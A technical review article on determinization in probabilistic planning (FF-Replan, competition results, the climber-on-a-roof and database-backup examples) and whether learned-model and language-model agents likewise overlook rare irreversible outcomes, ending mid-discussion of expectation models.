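# Planning on expected outcomes: do learned-model and language-model agents overlook rare, irreversible results?

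## Planning on one outcome per action and replanning when it fails

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions leading from a present situation to a desired one. A classical planner assumes that every action has exactly one result, while a probabilistic planner allows for several. A gripper may drop the block it holds, or a tyre may burst on the road, and the planner has to choose an action before the result is known. Solving such problems exactly takes a lot of computation, so many planners treat each action as if it had a single result, a simplification called determinization, and plan again from wherever they end up when something else happens. The best-known weakness of determinization is its handling of unlikely results that cannot be reversed.

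Two newer kinds of agent plan in ways that resemble the shortcut. Some learn a model of their surroundings from data and search for good actions inside it. Others are language models that call tools in a loop, read the results and try again when a call fails. There are three competing answers to whether these agents also overlook rare, irreversible results. One is that they do, another is that it seldom matters, and the third is that the fault lies in the agent's model of the world rather than its planning. The older planners are the natural place to start because the researchers who studied them knew every probability exactly and could count how often the shortcut failed.

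### States, goals and dead ends

The usual way to describe a decision under uncertainty is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after an action, and the rewards or penalties along the way. Suppose someone has to file a tax return before midnight from a laptop whose disk is full. A state records which files exist, how much space is free, the time, and whether the return has been filed. Two actions free up space. Deleting old files by hand takes twenty minutes and is safe. Running an automatic cleaner takes one minute, and in 95 runs out of 100 it removes only junk. In four runs out of 100 it also deletes the only copy of some holiday photos, and in one run it deletes the only copy of a wage statement needed for the return.

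Both accidents are irreversible because no available action can undo them, but only losing the wage statement prevents the person from filing the return on time. That loss leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Every step from a solvable state into a dead end is irreversible, since if some action could restore the earlier state, the goal would be reachable again. But many irreversible outcomes, such as losing the photos, are not dead ends. If the MDP counts only minutes as costs and its only goal is a filed return, losing the photos adds no cost, and a planner that loses them can still get a perfect score.

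For problems with a goal, planning researchers mostly use a variant of the MDP called the stochastic shortest path problem. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a cost C(s,a), an initial state and a set of goal states. Every action costs something until the agent reaches a goal, and nothing afterwards. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. The value function V gives the expected cost still to come from each state, and for the best policy it satisfies

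V(s) = min over a of { C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) }

where the sum runs over every possible next state. Rare outcomes enter through that sum. The lost wage statement has a weight of only 0.01, but the weight multiplies whatever a missed deadline costs. If missing it is as bad as about 1,900 minutes of work or more, the twenty careful minutes are the better choice, since the cleaner saves only nineteen.

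Strictly speaking, the definition assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends. Planners that allow dead ends need another objective, such as maximizing the chance of reaching the goal. No efficient general method is known for checking beforehand whether a problem has dead ends. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, show that this check is PSPACE-hard even when every action has one certain result.

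The formula is also slow to solve. A policy may have to cover a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description, and Pineda and Zilberstein cite a proof that even deciding whether a plan exists for a compactly described problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Deterministic planners had become very fast by the early 2000s, which made it attractive to plan as if each action had only one outcome.

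### How FF-Replan works

The planner that made the shortcut famous is FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, gave its first technical description. It wraps a loop around FF, Hoffmann and Nebel's deterministic planner:

1. Determinize. Before the first action, FF-Replan rewrites the problem so that each probabilistic action becomes one or more actions with a single certain result.
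2. Plan. FF computes a complete sequence of actions from the current state to the goal in the rewritten problem.
3. Act. FF-Replan runs through the plan in simulation, stores each state it passes with the action to take there, and carries out the first action in the real environment.
4. Compare. The environment returns a new state, and FF-Replan looks it up in the stored table. If the state is there, it takes the stored action.
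5. Replan. If the state is missing, FF-Replan calls FF again with that state as the starting point. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

Röger and Keller (2018), in their university lecture course *Planning and Optimization*, teach a simpler version that plans afresh after every action. It has the same blind spots, because they come from rewriting the problem as deterministic and not from how often the planner runs. They judge the method well suited to actions that either succeed or fail, and to cases where the probabilities are unreliable, as with a robot crossing uncertain terrain. They also warn that it can get stuck in a cycle. FF-Replan determinizes once and never revises the result, so it treats an action that has just failed as equally reliable on the next attempt.

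Replanning works only if the goal can still be reached from the new state. If a block falls on the table, FF finds a plan that begins by picking it up. But if the wage statement is gone, no plan exists for the replanning step to find, even though the comparison step correctly detects the unexpected result.

Determinization also removes the reason to take precautions. Suppose the person with the full disk could spend three minutes copying the wage statement to a memory stick before running the cleaner. In a model where the cleaner removes only junk, making the copy has no benefit, so a planner looking for a short plan will leave it out. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) reports the same effect where the uncertainty concerns hidden facts instead of random results. In variations on the Wumpus problem, where an agent crosses a grid that hides deadly cells,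 a replanner that assumes a layout in which its path is safe moves ahead without sensing for danger. A planner that tracks every possible layout detects that the agent would die in some of them.

### Single-outcome and all-outcomes determinization

Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of rewriting an action. One, single-outcome determinization, keeps one result and deletes the rest. The version that won in 2004 kept the most probable result. In the laptop example, the modeled cleaner only removes junk. The loss of the wage statement is missing from the model, not just assigned a low probability, so the planner cannot find it by searching longer.

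All-outcomes determinization turns each possible result of an action into a separate action. The cleaner becomes three actions: clean and lose nothing, clean and lose the photos, and clean and lose the wage statement. The model now includes the dead end, but the planner can choose among the three, so any plan for filing the return uses the harmless one. In the real environment, all three are the same button, and the agent can't choose which result follows when it presses it.

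With this variant, FF-Replan takes an action only if some sequence starting with it has a nonzero probability of reaching the goal, and it stops acting once it enters a dead end. This guarantee is weak, because an action that works once in a million times qualifies as well as one that works 99 times in 100, and the planner has no information to tell them apart. As Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, it makes no attempt to avoid actions with a substantial chance of disaster.

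Assuming success can be useful, however. In one air-travel problem from the 2004 competition, each attempt to board a plane succeeded one time in 20, and each attempt to leave it one time in 30. A failed attempt changed nothing, so the right policy was to keep trying. The single-outcome planner kept only the most likely outcome, which was no change. This left it with a problem that had no solution, and it failed all 30 trials. The all-outcomes planner assumed success, tried again after each failure, and reached the goal in all 30. Planning only on the most likely outcome can therefore exclude rare helpful outcomes as easily as harmful ones.

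### The most likely, the mean and the best

Jiménez, Coles and Smith, who built a planner meant to need less replanning, describe FF-Replan as keeping only the "nominal effect" of each action. The term is useful because it doesn't specify which result the planner treats as nominal. People ordinarily call this result the "expected outcome", which can mean three different things.

One way to choose the outcome is to keep the most likely one, as the 2004 winner did. This drops every other result, however serious its consequences. Which outcome counts as most likely also depends on how finely the results are described. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) tested FF-Replan on rules that a program had learned from experience. Often two or three outcomes had similar probabilities, so keeping only one seemed arbitrary. In other rules, the result a person would call normal was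 split into several low-probability variants that differed only in details irrelevant to the task, such as whether an object stood upright. A different outcome could then be the most probable simply because it had not been split. FF-Replan performed poorly on these rules even when it kept the most probable result.

A planner can also use the mean outcome, but this works only for quantities, and averaging can produce a state that never occurs. Suppose a tax return is due at midnight, and uploading it takes 10 minutes on nine evenings out of ten and 110 minutes on the tenth, when the server is jammed. The mean is 20 minutes, though no upload takes that time. Someone who plans on the mean and starts at 23:30 expects to finish at 23:50, but misses the deadline one evening in ten. At 23:45, the same person would conclude that it is already too late, though nine times in ten the return would go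 in at 23:55. Unlike the most likely outcome, the mean reflects the rare result, but planning on it treats a small chance of a disastrous delay as a short delay that is certain to happen.

Planning on the mean outcome differs from maximizing expected value, though the two are easy to confuse. To maximize expected value, the formula for V evaluates each possible next state and then averages the values. Planning on the mean averages the states first and then evaluates the average state. The two methods agree when value falls in proportion to the delay, but they differ at a deadline or the edge of a cliff.

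All-outcomes determinization amounts to assuming that each action will have its best outcome, at least when the planner looks for the shortest route. The model includes every rare disaster, but none of them affects the plan. Yoon and colleagues observe that this works well whenever the most helpful outcome is also quite likely, which they think is often the case in real problems.

### A climber on a roof

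Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, devised a small problem in which these assumptions fail. In the version from *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a blog post that restates their analysis informally, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone nearby will certainly put the ladder back up. The person can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

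Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two steps and always works. Climbing down unaided saves a step but is fatal 40% of the time, so the longer plan is better for anyone who values survival more than saving a step.

| What the planner assumes | Unaided climb | Call, then ladder | Choice | True chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | 1 step, certain success | 2 steps | Climb | 60% |
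| All outcomes, each action costs 1 | 1 step, success chosen | 2 steps | Climb | 60% |
| All outcomes, cost is −ln(probability) | 0.51 | 0 | Call | 100% |
| No determinization, results weighed by probability | 60% success | 100% success | Call | 100% |

Single-outcome determinization keeps only the 60% outcome and drops the fall, so the unaided climb looks like a safe one-step plan. All-outcomes determinization produces two actions, "climb and arrive" and "climb and die", each with a cost of 1, and the shortest plan uses "climb and arrive". Setting each action's cost to the negative logarithm of its outcome's probability gives unlikely outcomes high costs and solves this problem correctly, but the post adds that this method gives suboptimal plans on many others. The mean isn't meaningful here because the climber either lives or dies. If a designer coded survival as 1 and death as 0 and rounded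 the average of 0.6 to the nearest whole number, the planner would climb.

The two versions of FF-Replan differ in how much risk they ignore. The single-outcome planner ignores any risk below one half. If the chance of a fatal fall rises from 40% to 60%, death becomes the most likely result of climbing, so the planner calls for help, which is now its only way to reach the ground alive. The all-outcomes planner, when looking for the shortest plan, ignores any risk short of certainty, so it still climbs at 60% and would do so even at 99%.

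Replanning doesn't help in either case. If the climber falls, no plan can reach the goal. A safe landing matches the prediction, so it doesn't trigger replanning. This happens in six out of ten runs, and each success seems to confirm the model.

### When the shortcut costs something

Little and Thiébaux used the climber example to introduce a general criterion. They call a problem "probabilistically interesting" when a planner that determinizes it loses information it needs and does worse than one that reasons about the probabilities. The blog post explains their conditions. There must be more than one path from the start to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which one it follows where they diverge; if luck alone decides, better planning can't help. There must also be a dead end that the agent can avoid in a non-trivial way, meaning that at some state on the way to the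 goal, two actions carry different risks of ending in the dead end, but both leave some chance of success.

The last condition excludes the most problems. It rules out those with no dead ends, those where every dead end is unavoidable, and those where the dangerous action has no chance of reaching the goal, since even a determinizing planner has no reason to take such an action. The climber and the laptop with the wage statement meet every condition, but ordinary blocks world does not. *ASNets* (2019) describes a version in which the gripper fails 25% of the time and drops the block on the table. This version has no dead ends, so a planner can solve it by planning deterministically and replanning after each slip, with an average of one and a third attempts per move.

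The criterion covers only the probability of reaching the goal, so a replanner may still waste a good deal of effort on an "uninteresting" problem. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan checks the table on the way, while FF-Replan goes to the desk first and has to turn back if the cup is not there. The criterion also leaves out losses that don't affect the goal. A cleaner that destroys holiday photos creates no dead end, so if the photos were the only thing at risk, the laptop problem would count as uninteresting even if the owner valued them highly.

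A determinization can still work on a problem that meets the conditions. Little and Thiébaux also introduced triangle tyre world, where a car must cross a triangular road network and each move carries a 50% risk of a flat tyre. A car with a flat needs a spare before it can move again, and only one route has spares at every stop. A planner that ignores flats takes a short route. If three moves in a row end at places without spares, the car has a one in eight chance of completing them without a flat. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that planning as if a flat always occurs yields the optimal policy on networks of any size. One outcome per move is therefore enough here, but choosing the right one requires knowing which outcome is dangerous. Keeping the most likely outcome doesn't identify it, because the odds are even, and neither does keeping every outcome and letting the planner pick.

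### The competition results of 2004 and 2006

The competitions put the shortcut to a practical test. A server sent each planner a starting state and a goal, then answered each action with a new state drawn according to the stated probabilities. Planners had up to 30 trials per problem, and in 2004 a total of 15 minutes for all 30. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan was the official entrant that year. Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems afterwards. The successes out of 30 on most of the problems were these:

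| Problem | What a bad result does | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and boxes (14 problems) | Block drops or truck reaches the wrong city; repairable | 30 on twelve, 0 on two | 30 on all | 30 on all |
| Air travel with slow boarding | Nothing; try again | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tyres, rescue service available | Costs a penalty | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tyres, no rescue service | Flat without a spare is a dead end | 7 | 7 | 30 |
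| Towers of Hanoi, risky double moves | Can be a dead end | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | Can destroy a block or the table; dead end | 3 | 5 | 0 |

FF-Replan was close to unbeatable where failures were harmless. On the blocks and boxes problems, it dominated all the entrants that worked without hints from human experts. Yoon and colleagues attribute the single-outcome version's two blank results to slow planning on large instances, not to the probabilities. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), from a rival entrant, similarly notes that the best policy on these problems is very close to the plan for the deterministic version. It adds that FF-Replan failed on problems with a different structure, which several other planners solved easily.

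The two tyre problems are close to a controlled comparison, because they are similar except that in one the driver can call for a spare, at a penalty. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials with that option and in 7 without it. Another entrant reached the goal in all 30 trials of the harder problem, so a low-risk route existed and FF-Replan did not look for it. *mGPT* (2011), which describes a planner that scored 16 on that problem, calls some of the domain's dead ends unavoidable, which makes the other entrant's perfect score more impressive. This is only one pair of problems with 30 trials each, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

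Exploding blocks is weaker evidence against determinization than its name suggests. Putting a block down may detonate it and destroy whatever lies beneath, so the safe strategy is to set it off on something the goal does not need before building the tower. Single-outcome determinization cannot represent the explosion, so one might predict a result like its 3 successes in 30 trials. Yoon and colleagues write that only the all-outcomes version had any success on this problem, though they list three successes for the single-outcome version. The two versions differ by only two trials, which means little. Every planner outside the FF-Replan family scored zero, including those that reasoned about probabilities explicitly, so the problem does not isolate the effect of determinizing. The mGPT paper attributes many of that planner's difficulties in the competition to the way the organizers had encoded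 the problems.

*Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) does not list FF-Replan among the four finalists, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the competition's 135 problems. The all-outcomes version beat FPG, the official winner, in eight of the nine domains. Averaged over the domains, the all-outcomes version succeeded in about 77% of trials, against 54% for FPG and 41% for the single-outcome version, which scored zero in three domains. Its successful runs were sometimes long, averaging 73 actions in blocks world, compared with 37 for the planner that solved every problem there.

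Five of the nine domains contained dead ends, and the all-outcomes version led in three of them. Yoon and colleagues found that the dead ends mattered less than they appeared to, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2004 diagnosis. The new exploding-blocks problems were much easier than the old one because a planner could mostly ignore explosions, and both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 51.56% of trials. In tyre world, where the all-outcomes version succeeded in 82% of trials, many instances needed no careful choice of route, and in some that did, the planner seems to have had no flat tyres. They add that the planners that weighed probabilities scaled poorly, so FF-Replan often won just by producing an answer. Even on the easier exploding-blocks problems, a prototype that added one step of averaged look-ahead, a technique called policy rollout, beat plain FF-Replan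 by a significant margin.

The winning system's developers attributed its impressive performance to the competition, where most problems did not exercise the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested that future organizers test problems on a replanner while designing them, to make sure that it does badly. The benchmarks did change, and *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) still tests its planner on exploding blocks and triangle tyre world, which it lists as probabilistically interesting problems.

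Determinization remained in use despite the criticism. By Röger and Keller's count, the winner of every probabilistic track from 2004 to 2018 used it somewhere, although from 2011 on the winners used it only to guide a search that could correct its mistakes. Plain FF-Replan is also still used where computing power is limited. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) uses the single-outcome version for a simulated mobile robot that had to find an umbrella and put it in a bag, with only people's hints about where the two might be. The robot plans on the most likely locations and has to look elsewhere when a hint is wrong.

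## The case that learned-model and language-model agents share the blind spot

Any agent that plans as if each action had one certain result should share FF-Replan's weakness, because that weakness doesn't depend on FF or on hand-written problem descriptions. The first of the three answers is that many newer agents do plan this way. A planner with a learned model often works from one predicted next state per action. A language-model agent that lists its tool calls in advance writes each one as if the previous one had worked. If a rare result then destroys something the agent can't restore, a new plan comes too late.

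### Matching the parts of FF-Replan

Learned models differ greatly in their internals, but planners use most of them in a similar way. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. The agent proposes an action, the model predicts the next state, and the agent receives the prediction in some form, such as a score, an image or a sentence. The agent compares the predictions for several actions and picks one. They find this pattern both in models that predict abstract numerical states and in language models that describe the next state in words. FF uses its rewritten problem in much the same way, to get one next state for each action it considers.

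The rest of FF-Replan can be matched as follows:

| Part | FF-Replan | Planner with a learned model | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Problem description, rewritten so that each action has one result | Network trained to predict the next state | The language model's own expectation of what a call will do, or a second model's prediction |
| Chosen outcome | The most probable result, or the most helpful one | The one state the planner takes from the network | The result that the next step takes for granted |
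| Plan | Full sequence of actions from FF | Sequence with the best predicted score | Written list of steps, or only the next call |
| Surprise | New state is missing from the stored table | Observed state differs from the prediction | Error message, or output that doesn't fit the plan |
| Replanning | FF runs again from the new state | Search runs again, often after every action | Model retries the call or rewrites the remaining steps |

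The matching is an inference, but some published agents fit it closely. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a language model drafts an action and a separate model predicts the resulting observation. The agent sees the prediction only if the prediction's confidence is above a threshold. After the agent acts, the system compares the real observation with the prediction, and if they differ, another language model writes a rule to improve later predictions. FF-Replan has no equivalent of this last step because it never revises its determinization, but a rule written after an irreversible loss can only help the next time.

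The "chosen outcome" row needs a caveat, because a learned model can contain a rare result that never enters the plan. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) notes that a language model used to predict the next state defines a probability distribution, p(s′|s,a). If the planner draws one prediction and continues from there, the planner is what discards the other outcomes. A deterministic learned model is closer to FF-Replan's single-outcome version, which Yoon and colleagues call "completely unaware" of the dead ends it has dropped. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that deterministic models "may blur over genuinely uncertain futures", which sounds more like planning on the mean than on the most likely result.

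The match is weakest when a language-model agent never writes down a prediction. A common design called ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, interpret this reasoning as planning over an internal model of the world. That is a modeling assumption, and an agent might instead produce whichever command usually comes next in similar text, without considering any outcome. Many agents also don't make long plans. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, knew of no established web agent that strictly wrote a full plan before acting, so they built one. Step-by-step agents choose an action, look at the resulting page and choose again. They resemble the simpler version of FF-Replan, which replans after every action and has the same blind spot.

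Language-model agents may be in a worse position to notice surprises than FF-Replan, which received the exact new state from the competition server. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, note that a planner directing language-model agents has to rely on agents to determine the current state, and that these agents can get it wrong. A failure may then go by without any replanning. When the agent does replan, the new plan can be better. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that web agents completed significantly more subgoals after one round of replanning, even though their new plans matched human plans less well. The gain came from replanning after exploring the site, and exploring is a good way to learn only if it does no lasting damage.

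### Four conditions for inheriting the weakness

An agent can have all these parts and still never suffer from the weakness. Four conditions must hold together:

1. The agent's choice rests on one outcome per action. The other outcomes may be missing from the model, or the planner may be free to pick the one it likes.
2. The neglected outcome is irreversible.
3. A safer action exists, and the agent could have taken it.
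4. Nothing else in the agent makes up for the neglect, such as a trained value function or a learned habit of caution.

The condition that a safer action be available comes from Little and Thiébaux, who require that the agent be able to avoid the dead end. The irreversibility condition is broader than theirs because it also covers losses that leave the goal within reach, like the holiday photos. The last condition has no counterpart in their analysis. They studied planners whose only information about danger was in the problem description, while a trained agent may have learned some caution elsewhere.

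Whether a value function accounts for rare losses depends on what it evaluates. If a planner predicts that a risky action will succeed and evaluates only the predicted state, even a perfect value function returns a high score, because success is a good state, and the planner misses the risk. A function that scores the action itself, trained on the results of taking it, can include the losses in its average. So can a value function for an earlier state from which agents often took the risk. In both cases, the training data must contain enough of the rare losses for the average to be right.

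### Changing a database without a backup

An invented example puts numbers on the conditions. An agent has to change the structure of a database. Making the change in place takes 5 minutes, but 1% of the time it destroys the data. Backing up first brings the total to 15 minutes and is safe. If L is the cost of losing the data, in minutes of work, and the time for any second attempt is left out, the expected costs are

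in place: 5 + 0.01 · L
backup first: 15

The two options have the same expected time when L is 1,000 minutes, a little under 17 hours. Skipping the backup is right only if replacing the data would take less time than that. If rebuilding it would take three 40-hour weeks, L is 7,200 minutes, and the expected time is 77 minutes for the change in place and 15 minutes with a backup.

A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome compares 5 minutes with 15 and skips the backup however valuable the data is, because L appears only in the outcome it dropped. All-outcomes determinization also skips the backup, because the shortest plan uses the version of the change that keeps the data. A model that predicted the mean number of surviving rows would forecast a database with 99% of its contents, which looks like a minor loss.

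Sampling several futures often fails to reveal a rare loss. Even with a perfectly accurate model, ten independent predictions contain no loss about 90% of the time, and a planner needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that simulating futures may require many samples and can still miss unlikely outcomes. In their example, a model samples futures in which a car's blind spot is empty, and the car changes lanes when another vehicle is actually there. The driver can remove that uncertainty by looking, because the other vehicle is already in the next lane. But no inspection will reveal whether a truly random failure is about to destroy the database, so the agent has to prepare by making a copy.

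The neglect stops mattering if the story changes slightly. If the hosting company keeps automatic copies and restoring one takes an hour, the loss is reversible, L falls to about 60, and skipping the backup is the better choice. If the disk has no room for a copy and the agent must make the change now without asking anyone, no safer action exists, so a careful planner and a careless one do the same thing. An agent might also behave safely without estimating any probability, backing up the data out of habit because the manuals and scripts in its training data nearly always do so.

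Experience does little to correct this blind spot, since an agent that makes this change 20 times without a backup has about an 82% chance of losing nothing. Skipping the backups also saves it 200 minutes. When a loss does occur, the agent may not notice, because the command can finish without an error and leave an empty database with exactly the structure the task called for.

### How much of the argument is already published

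The claim that language-model agents consider too few outcomes has the clearest published support. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *PlanU* that most methods for making decisions with language models overlook environmental uncertainty, meaning randomness in what an action does. They distinguish it from randomness in the language model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. Many methods handle the model's randomness by collecting several answers. For example, RAP, an earlier planner that searches a tree of predicted states, queries its model several times and continues with the most frequent next state.

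Such a vote makes sense if the samples are noisy attempts at one correct answer, but if the action really has two possible results, the vote discards the rare one as an error, and taking more samples makes this more certain. In the database example, RAP's rule would amount to most-likely-outcome determinization, though Deng and colleagues don't use that term. They describe one exception to the general neglect, DeLLMa, which forecasts the probabilities of hidden factors, but they consider it unsuitable for multi-step tasks because it doesn't use feedback from the environment. Their review covers research methods and proposes a rival method, so it is weaker evidence about the agents that companies now sell.

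Work on web agents provides separate evidence that planners assume actions can be undone. A tree search on a website tries one action and returns to an earlier page if another looks more promising. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) write in *WebOperator* that existing searches assume every action is reversible. They list five earlier methods with no special handling for "destructive" actions, which change something lasting, such as deleting an item or submitting a form. This mistake differs from ignoring an unlikely result, because deleting an item has the expected effect. An agent with perfect predictions would still cause harm if it deleted the item only to see the next page. But a planner that treats every step as reversible also has no reason to search for rare results that can't be undone.

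Jeong and colleagues come closest to rebuilding all-outcomes determinization, again without using the name. In their system, TAPE, a language model writes several plans with a predicted state after each action. TAPE merges these plans into a graph, and a solver picks the best path. When an observation doesn't match the prediction, TAPE builds a new graph and picks again. Each link in the graph joins an action to one resulting state. If the model predicts in one plan that the database change keeps the data and in another that it loses the data, the formulas allow two links for the same command, and the solver can choose the one that keeps the data.

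Their definition of a planning error has a similar gap. An action is "viable" if it leaves any chance of reaching the goal, and only choosing a non-viable action counts as an error. If the goal includes keeping the data, changing the database in place is viable at a 1% risk of loss and would still be viable at 99%. Yoon and colleagues could offer the same weak guarantee for FF-Replan. Jeong and colleagues find that ReAct agents are highly ineffective when a few mistakes can make the goal unreachable. But their main illustration is Sokoban, a puzzle where pushing a box against a wall can make the level unsolvable. The result of that push is certain, so a more thorough search would find the danger, and the example doesn't test how an agent handles bad luck.

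Shahnovsky and Dror match step-by-step language-model agents to breadth-first search, tree-search agents to best-first search, and agents that plan everything in advance to depth-first search. In their textbook forms, these older planning methods all assume that an action leads to one known state, but Shahnovsky and Dror use the mapping to diagnose other failures, such as an agent losing track of its goal.

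Daneshi and colleagues propose that a classical planner decide which language-model agents to call and in what order, for example to book a flight and then a hotel. They expect the agents to fail eventually, so their system retries after simple failures and replans when a result conflicts with the plan. They also suggest choosing plans that avoid dead ends. They distinguish chance failures from results that an agent can choose, such as which flight to book. All-outcomes determinization treats both as choices, which is reasonable for the flight but wrong for the failure.

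No one appears to have published an explicit comparison between these agents and determinization. The neglect of random results, the assumption of reversibility, and the use of retrying and replanning all have published sources. The part-by-part matching, the combined list of conditions, and the conclusion that these agents share FF-Replan's weakness are inferences from those sources.

The inference is least secure on whether agents have learned caution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) offers some evidence that they have not. It tested four language models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions. When agents could inspect the state before acting, they did not, and they committed to potentially dangerous or impossible actions. However, their most frequent failure was choosing actions that could not work in the current state, which suggests a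 poor grasp of the rules at least as much as a disregard for risk. The paper recommends adding a validator that blocks such actions. That would not protect the database, because the change works without a backup 99 times out of 100.

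## The case that expected outcomes and retrying are usually enough

For a large class of problems, an agent can plan on one outcome per action and choose as well as a planner that weighs every outcome. Economists proved this in the 1950s, and control engineers still build controllers on the result. It supports the second answer, that the shortcut seldom matters. On this view, ignoring the other outcomes usually does little harm, retrying fixes most of what goes wrong, and weighing every outcome takes more computation than it is worth.

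### Certainty equivalence

Under certain conditions, the best action in an uncertain problem is also the best action in a simpler problem where every random quantity equals its mean. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon's *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function* (Econometric Society, 1956) is a paper on the subject. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) showed that the equivalence holds for the first action of a plan, which is all an agent needs if it replans after every action.

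The standard conditions are that the next state is a linear function of the state and the action plus some noise, that costs are quadratic, and that the noise doesn't depend on the action. In one dimension, let the next state be s′ = m + w. Here m = f·s + g·a is the mean next state, and w is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the cost still to come is V(s) = P·s² + k, then

E[V(s′)] = P·m² + 2P·m·E[w] + P·E[w²] + k = V(m) + P·σ²

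The expected value of the next state is therefore the value of the mean next state plus a constant. The action changes m but not P·σ², so the noise doesn't affect which action is best. Minimizing a quadratic cost over the action leaves another quadratic in s, so V has the same form one step earlier, and the same argument applies at every step back to the first.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically with f = 0.9, g = 1, a cost of s² + a² per step and noise with a standard deviation σ from 0 to 3. The best action is about −0.52 times the state at every noise level, but the expected total cost rises by about 28σ², or roughly 250 when σ = 3. An agent that ignored the noise would therefore still act optimally, though it would badly underestimate its costs.

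However, if stronger actions produced more noise, the term P·σ² would depend on the action, and a planner using the mean would act too forcefully. The theorem also covers only the mean outcome, so it doesn't justify planning on the most helpful outcome, or on the most likely one unless that equals the mean.

With other costs, planning on the mean can do worse than the best plan, though sometimes only by a limited amount. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves that its average cost is at most three times the lowest possible when the cost is the distance between the action and the random quantity. The worst cases involve a rare, large outcome. Suppose a number is −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 99 in the other, and a planner must guess −1 or +1. The mean is 0, so a planner using only the mean would rate both guesses equally. Guessing +1 costs 2.96 on average, while guessing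 −1 costs 1. The rare outcome costs about the same whichever guess the planner makes, so preparing for it gains little, but it pulls the mean away from the usual value.

### Learned models and nonlinear problems

A learned model adds another kind of uncertainty because it may be wrong. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies controllers that fit a linear model to data and then treat it as exact. If the fitted parameters are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the controller's performance falls short of optimal by at most a constant times ε². The best earlier guarantee, for a controller designed to withstand model errors, was proportional to ε. Since ε typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, 100 times as much data reduces the first bound a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. *Statistical Learning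 Theory for Control* (2022) reports that no strategy for this problem can do better by more than a constant factor.

This result requires a fairly good model. Mania and colleagues note that the simple controller may fail to stabilize the system at a much smaller model error than the cautious one, and they consider caution important when the error is moderate. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) likewise shows that a policy that is optimal for a learned model can be suboptimal in the worst case the model's error allows. Its bound on that loss weakens as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative once the permitted divergence between model and reality exceeds about 0.00005.

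A decision maker who distrusts a model can sometimes keep the same planning method. In linear-quadratic problems, the usual method is to plan as if the future were known, then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, find that a decision maker who wants protection against a faulty model can keep the planning step and change only the forecasts.

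The loss grows with the square of the error because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small mistake in the action raises the cost very little. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that this reasoning applies to any model whose cost is twice differentiable. In *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for nonlinear systems whose controller plans as if there were no noise and replans after every action. In smooth problems without constraints, ignoring noise of size σ changes the chosen action by order σ² and raises the cost by order σ⁴. When the noise is small, halving it cuts the loss to about a sixteenth.

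They tested this on a system that drifts away from zero unless the controller pushes it back, with a steep penalty for states below −0.1. Each of ten steps added or subtracted σ with equal probability, so they could work through all 1,024 possible sequences. The loss followed the fourth-power rule until σ reached about 0.1. Above that, the rule failed for the larger starting values because the penalty began to affect the result. They conclude that planning for uncertainty can do much better only when disturbances are large or constraints are present. An unlikely dead end usually involves both, because the disturbance, though rare, is large and the dead end acts as a constraint.

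### Models that predict only the mean

Agents that learn from rewards seldom have quadratic costs, but planning on the mean can be exact for them too. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of learned model. A distribution model gives the probability of every next state, a sample model draws one at random, and an expectation model gives the mean. If the agent describes each state by m numbers, called features, the mean also takes m numbers. Describing how pairs of features vary together takes m × m numbers, and triples take m × m × m. A sample model avoids that growth, but the planner must draw many samples to get a representative picture.

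An expectation model loses nothing if the value function is linear in the features, which means that a state with features x has the value θ·x for some fixed list of weights θ. In that case

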